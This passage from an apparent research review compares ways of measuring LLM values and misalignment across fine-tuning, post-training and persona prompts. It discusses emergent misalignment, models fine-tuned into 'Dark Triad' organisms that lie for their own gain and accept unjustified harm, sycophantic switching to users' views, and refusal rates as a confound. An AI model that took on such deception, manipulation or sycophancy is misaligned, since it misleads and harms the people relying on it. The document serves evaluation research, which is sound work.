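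The same rule would work for probability scores and would have made Haseeb and Tahir's results easier to interpret. They trained a model on good medical advice and report that its S on the validation pairs is −0.151. But they don't give the original model's S on those pairs, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.29 shift harmless training would also have produced.

Gupta and colleagues show that this baseline can be well above zero in generated answers too. The judge rated 5.88% of Llama 3.1 8B's coherent answers as misaligned after fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after fine-tuning on crude toilet-related material. Neither dataset was harmful, but both were unusual, so factual questions and answers may give too low a baseline for unusual data.

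A shift that passes the floor still only shows a change in multiple-choice answers. Chen and colleagues removed suspicious examples from ordinary chat data and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the rest. This lowered the average rise in misaligned choices from 1.28 to 1.17 percentage points. In conversations of up to 30 turns, a judge rated how concerning the model's behaviour was from 1 to 10. The average was 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data, a difference the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Both effects are very small, so this is weak evidence that the measures conflict.

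### Designing a fair comparison

Every measure should use the same prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that fine-tuning has less effect on prompts whose internal representations in the model are further from the training data. If researchers score probabilities on one set of prompts and answers on another, as in Haseeb and Tahir's main results, the measures can differ because one set is closer to the training data.

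Each harmful fine-tune also needs a harmless one on the same prompts, ideally several. Since the measures have different units, researchers could express each result relative to the harmless models:

standardised effect = (harmful result − mean harmless result) / standard deviation of harmless results

Suppose harmful training shifts S by 0.29, while harmless training shifts it by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standardised effect is 3.8. If the harmful training also produces 27% misaligned answers, and harmless training produces 2% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the effect is 25. Both measures would detect the change, but generated answers would separate harmful from harmless training far better. With a milder intervention that produces almost no bad answers, the probabilities might separate the two better.

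The harmless results should include several training runs with different random seeds, because two runs on the same data can give different results. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* used three seeds per experiment, while EMERGE used one. EMERGE's published confidence intervals therefore account for variation from the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

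Researchers should report coherence separately for every model. In EMERGE, the share of coherent answers fell in all eight models. It fell by 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3 8B, so that model's misalignment score covers a smaller and possibly unusual set of answers. Gentler training can limit this loss of coherence. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) chose learning rates so that it had to exclude only about 20% of the final answers.

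EMERGE already has most of what such a study needs. Anyone with the fine-tuned models could run the sequence mode on them and their controls, provided each prompt has both an aligned and a misaligned reply. The main extra work would be repeating some of the training with new seeds.

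## Post-training and persona prompts: which measures register the change

Nearly every chatbot goes through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example replies, followed by preference training, which teaches the model to favor some replies over others. Users may then add a persona prompt. Researchers have tracked models' values through all of these steps, but rarely with more than one or two kinds of measure.

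### Opinions during post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them at many points during training. The test had 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change. Each time, the model wrote five answers per question, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

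The scores do involve log-probabilities, but they are the judge's and not the tested model's. The researchers read the probability that GPT-4o gave to each of the three labels and averaged it over all answers on a topic. The drift is the change in that average:

drift(s) = share of stance s after training − share of stance s before

Supervised fine-tuning caused large shifts early in training. When Llama 3 3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and support by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the datasets, where 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

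However, a neutral answer can be either a balanced discussion or a refusal, and 62% of a sample of WildChat's neutral examples were refusals. Suppose a model supports immigration in 60% of its answers, opposes it in 20% and is neutral in 20%. If it starts refusing half of all questions at random, support falls to 30% and opposition to 10%, but supporting answers still outnumber opposing ones three to one.

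Preference training on UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, had smaller effects. The researchers compared PPO, which rewards replies that a separate reward model scores highly, with DPO and SimPO, which learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. All three methods lowered the neutral share by 0.05 to 0.24 on the three topics with published figures. Bhatia and colleagues call this minimal or no drift, which seems too strong, since SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

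They suspected that the two replies in a typical preference pair differ more in style than in values. To test this, they generated 9,453 pairs in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it. On immigration, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support by 0.53 when the supportive replies were the preferred ones, compared with 0.15 for SimPO and 0.00 for PPO. So preference training can change the opinions a model expresses if the paired replies take opposing positions.

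The comparison between methods is less convincing. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences to the methods' formulas, but DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of the other two. They also argue that DPO can only partly overturn a stance learned in supervised fine-tuning, yet on abortion it raised opposition by 0.90. The published drifts for the Alpaca-trained versions of Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B are identical on all 11 topics, so at least one set must be a mistake.

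### Refusals and the values of Olmo 3

The 2026 study *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* followed Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released the model from every training stage, along with the data. The study's test uses 43,960 user queries that each set two of 265 values against each other without asking about them directly. For each query, Claude Opus 4 wrote 14 sample replies, ranging from strongly against to strongly in favour of each value. A judge model used these samples to place Olmo's reply on a scale for each value. The value with the higher placement won the comparison, and a Bradley-Terry model, as in *Agent-ValueBench*, turned the wins into a ranking.

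The ranking changed most during supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and during DPO. It changed less during an earlier round of fine-tuning for reasoning and least during the final reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers that a program could check. Values related to safety, such as age-appropriateness and sensitivity to trauma, rose during supervised fine-tuning, then fell during DPO.

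This seems to contradict the finding that preference training does little. But in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a shorter account of the same work, Sun, Conmy and Engels attribute most of the change during DPO to Olmo becoming less willing to refuse. For some values, the sample replies that most favour the value are nearly all refusals. For example, a reply usually shows respect for intellectual property by declining the request. A model that refuses less often therefore scores lower on many such values at once.

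The two studies may have observed the same effect. In both, supervised fine-tuning made a model more reluctant to answer, and preference training partly reversed this. The reversal appears as a modest fall in neutral answers in *Value Drifts*, but as a large reordering in the other study's ranking of 265 values, many of which depend on refusals.

The Olmo researchers also built a version of the test without refusals, using queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had answered. The changes in values still correlated with how closely each value had been tied to refusing, though less strongly. Some of the shift therefore seems to be a broader change in caution, which is arguably a change in values but is closer to a single change than to 265 separate ones.

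The rankings also describe some models better than others. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, which introduced the ranking method, used the rankings to predict comparisons that were not used to calculate them. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok 4, compared with 50% for guessing. If a value moves up the ranking after training, a model like o4-mini may not choose it in many more conflicts with other values.

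### Comparing a base model with a chat model

Both studies start from a base model, which may not answer a question. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" to the base models' prompts to encourage an answer. This was sensible, but the first measurement therefore differs from the later ones in both prompt and training.

Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), the base version of OLMo 2 7B picked the same answer option on 98.7% to 100% of the questions. If that option is the conservative answer half the time, the model looks politically balanced. If the post-trained model gives conservative answers 40% of the time, it seems to have moved ten percentage points to the left, even though the base model's score contained almost no information about its views. Reading the option probabilities instead doesn't solve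 this, just as it doesn't solve response bias.

Rating scales have a similar problem. Suppose a model ignores the item in a share g of its answers and picks a number from 1 to 5 at random. If its average rating is μ when it does respond to the item, its expected score is

score = (1 − g) μ + 3g

With g = 0.6, a model with an agreeableness of 4.2 and a neuroticism of 1.8 would score 3.48 and 2.52. If training only teaches it to follow the format, so that g falls to 0, the scores become 4.2 and 1.8. The model then seems more agreeable and less neurotic, and its answers vary less between runs.

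Zhang and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, found that scores shifted in different directions from the base to the instruction-tuned versions of Bloom, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. They conclude that alignment redirects values and doesn't just make answers less variable. That may be right, but if the base models had different response biases, such as favouring different options, losing those biases would have the same effect.

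None of the usual remedies fully solves the problem. Keeping only valid answers can leave too few to analyse, as happened with most base models in *STONIC*. Giving each model the format that suits it mixes the effect of training with the effect of the format, as in Plisiecki and colleagues' comparison. Reversing the options would show how often the base model responds to their content. It is simpler to start the comparison after supervised fine-tuning, when every version can follow instructions, but this leaves out the stage that seems to produce the most change.

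### Self-reports and behavioural tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave a Big Five inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire to six small base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They used the scores to predict which answers came from a tuned model. An increase of one standard deviation in openness multiplied the odds that the answers came from a tuned model by 4.4 (coefficient 1.48). The same increase in agreeableness multiplied the odds by 2.1 (0.74), and in neuroticism by 0.30 (−1.20).

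The paper interprets the first coefficient to mean that tuned models score about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, but a logistic regression coefficient isn't a difference between averages. Answers also varied 40.0% less on the Big Five and 45.1% less on self-regulation after tuning. Fewer random answers could explain much of this drop in variation, as well as much of the higher agreeableness and lower neuroticism.

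To see whether self-reports predict behaviour, Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-tuned models tasks adapted from psychology:

- **Risk-taking:** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some win points and others lose them.
- **Social bias:** It pairs names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- **Honesty:** It answers factual questions and states its confidence twice. The researchers compare the first rating with its accuracy and with the second rating.
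- **Sycophancy:** It answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The score is how often it switches to the user's side.

About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and only 52% of those matched the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B was the only clear exception, at 82%.

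This is a hard test to pass, though. Within each model, self-reports varied only because the researchers changed the temperature, the default prompt and the random seed. If a model's agreeableness hardly varies, it can't correlate with anything, even if it strongly affects what the model does. Even in people, trait scores predict specific actions only weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20.

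### What persona prompts changed

A persona prompt creates the missing variation by deliberately changing the trait. Han and colleagues told the models to be agreeable or self-regulated, using three prompting styles for each. They then tested how well each score distinguished answers given with the persona from answers given without it.

| Persona | Measure | Coefficient across the three styles |
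|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 |

All the self-report effects were significant, but none of the effects on risk-taking were. The effect on sycophancy was significant in only some prompting styles. With a single predictor, as in the behavioural analyses, a coefficient of 0.32 corresponds to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

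If agreeableness and sycophancy were correlated at 0.20, as in a typical human study, we would expect a persona that raised agreeableness by two standard deviations to raise sycophancy by about 0.4 standard deviations. All three prompting styles fell short of that, but by much less than the contrast between coefficients of 4 and 0 suggests.

Several of the same researchers later tested whether more specific questions would work better. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards the task itself, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. The table gives the average correlation between the most relevant self-report and behaviour.

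| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate conversations, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, even in the same conversation. The specific questions predicted much more, partly because the model could still see its answers when it started the task. Writing that it would resist social pressure, for example, in effect prompted the model to do so. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the link between answers and behavior disappeared for sycophancy and held overall in only two of the 11 models.

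Personas made self-reports more repeatable between conversations, but they didn't restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it. On social bias, the more a model said it intended to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its associations were, so the self-reports predicted behaviour in the wrong direction.

### Training on questionnaire answers

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) found in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* that fine-tuning changed models' self-reports and moral choices together. The Dark Triad consists of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). The researchers fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, to answer questionnaire items about these traits with "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", whichever indicated more of the trait. They trained "light" versions on the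 same items with the opposite answers.

The smallest dataset had 36 items. The table shows results for the original models and the "dark" versions, which were trained on all three traits at once. The effect size is the share of variation explained by model version, and its calculation also includes the light versions and those trained on a single trait.

| Measure | Original | Dark | Effect size (η²) |
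|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism, from 1 to 5 | 2.73 | 3.99 | 0.68 |
| Psychopathy, from 1 to 5 | 2.16 | 3.57 | 0.52 |
| Accepts harm that has no good justification | 22.3% | 44.3% | 0.39 |
| Accepts harm that leads to a better outcome | 49.6% | 71.9% | 0.52 |
| Lies for its own gain, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.44 | 0.32 |
| Tells the truth to help someone, out of 3 | 2.41 | 2.31 | 0.05 |

The test questionnaire shared no items with the training data, so the models hadn't just memorised their answers. A general tendency to agree can't explain the results either, because half the training answers were "strongly disagree" and the light versions scored lower than the original models.

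The dilemma results are harder to interpret. Acceptance of harm rose by 22 percentage points in both kinds of dilemma, but accepting harm always meant answering that the action should be taken, so the models may have become less averse to harm or more inclined to say yes. Comparing the dark and light versions of the models on the dilemmas would help distinguish these explanations, since both versions learned the same answer format. Asking whether the model should refrain from the action would also help.

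The behavioural measures also closely resembled a questionnaire. The models responded to short descriptions with a number or a yes-or-no answer, even in the deception task. Lulla and colleagues left out the interactive games they had used with people, partly because those games depend on feedback between turns. They also report that the fine-tuned models became worse at following instructions and overfitted to short answers. It is therefore unclear whether a dark version would manipulate anyone in a longer conversation.

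### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that training changes a model more deeply than a prompt does. Narrow training may have changed the dark versions in ways a persona prompt can't, as with emergent misalignment. But training doesn't always have the larger effect. In *AgentHabit*, some prompts changed habits far more than light fine-tuning did. Lulla and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that prompting a model to be Machiavellian makes it more deceptive.

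The similarity between the intervention and the test seems to matter more. Strongly agreeing that manipulating people is fine nearly answers a question about lying for profit, while an instruction to be agreeable gives much less guidance on whether to change your mind about a moral dilemma. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) describes earlier work that found the same pattern. In that work, a persona's effects carried over to new situations when the words in its description matched the available actions, and the framing of the task mattered several times more than the persona.

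Researchers could separate the two explanations by swapping the interventions. They would give the original models a Dark Triad persona prompt and test them on Lulla and colleagues' dilemmas, then fine-tune models on agreeable questionnaire answers and test them for sycophancy. If similarity is the explanation, the prompt should change the dilemma answers and the fine-tuning should leave sycophancy almost unchanged.

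### No study here used all three measures

All five main studies relied on text that the models wrote, whether free answers, ratings or short choices.

| Study | Tested model's log-probabilities | Written answers | Self-reports | Agentic behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues | No | Free answers | No | No |
| *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* | No | Free answers | No | No |
| Han and colleagues | No | Short tasks | Yes | No |
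| Kocielnik and colleagues | No | Short tasks | Yes | No |
| Lulla and colleagues | No | Short choices | Yes | No |

The Olmo study would be the easiest to extend. Anyone can compute sequence log-probabilities for its 14 sample replies per query at each released checkpoint. A drop in the probability of the refusals among those replies during DPO would show that this measure also detects the change.

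Preference training needs extra care here, because DPO works by changing log-probabilities. For a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, it increases the margin

[log P(y⁺) − log P₀(y⁺)] − [log P(y⁻) − log P₀(y⁻)]

where P₀ is the model before DPO. A log-probability score on similar pairs will therefore almost certainly move. But the margin can grow even if both replies become less likely. If the preferred reply goes from −100 to −105 and the rejected one from −100 to −130, the margin rises by 25, and the model may now write something different from either. The pairs used for scoring should come from a different source than the training pairs, and researchers would still need to check the model's written answers.

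Agentic behaviour is the hardest measure to add. A base model can't reliably use tools, so the comparison would have to start after supervised fine-tuning. Small models may also fail for lack of ability, so the tasks would have to be easy enough for every checkpoint to complete. Otherwise, differences in behaviour could reflect ability rather than values.
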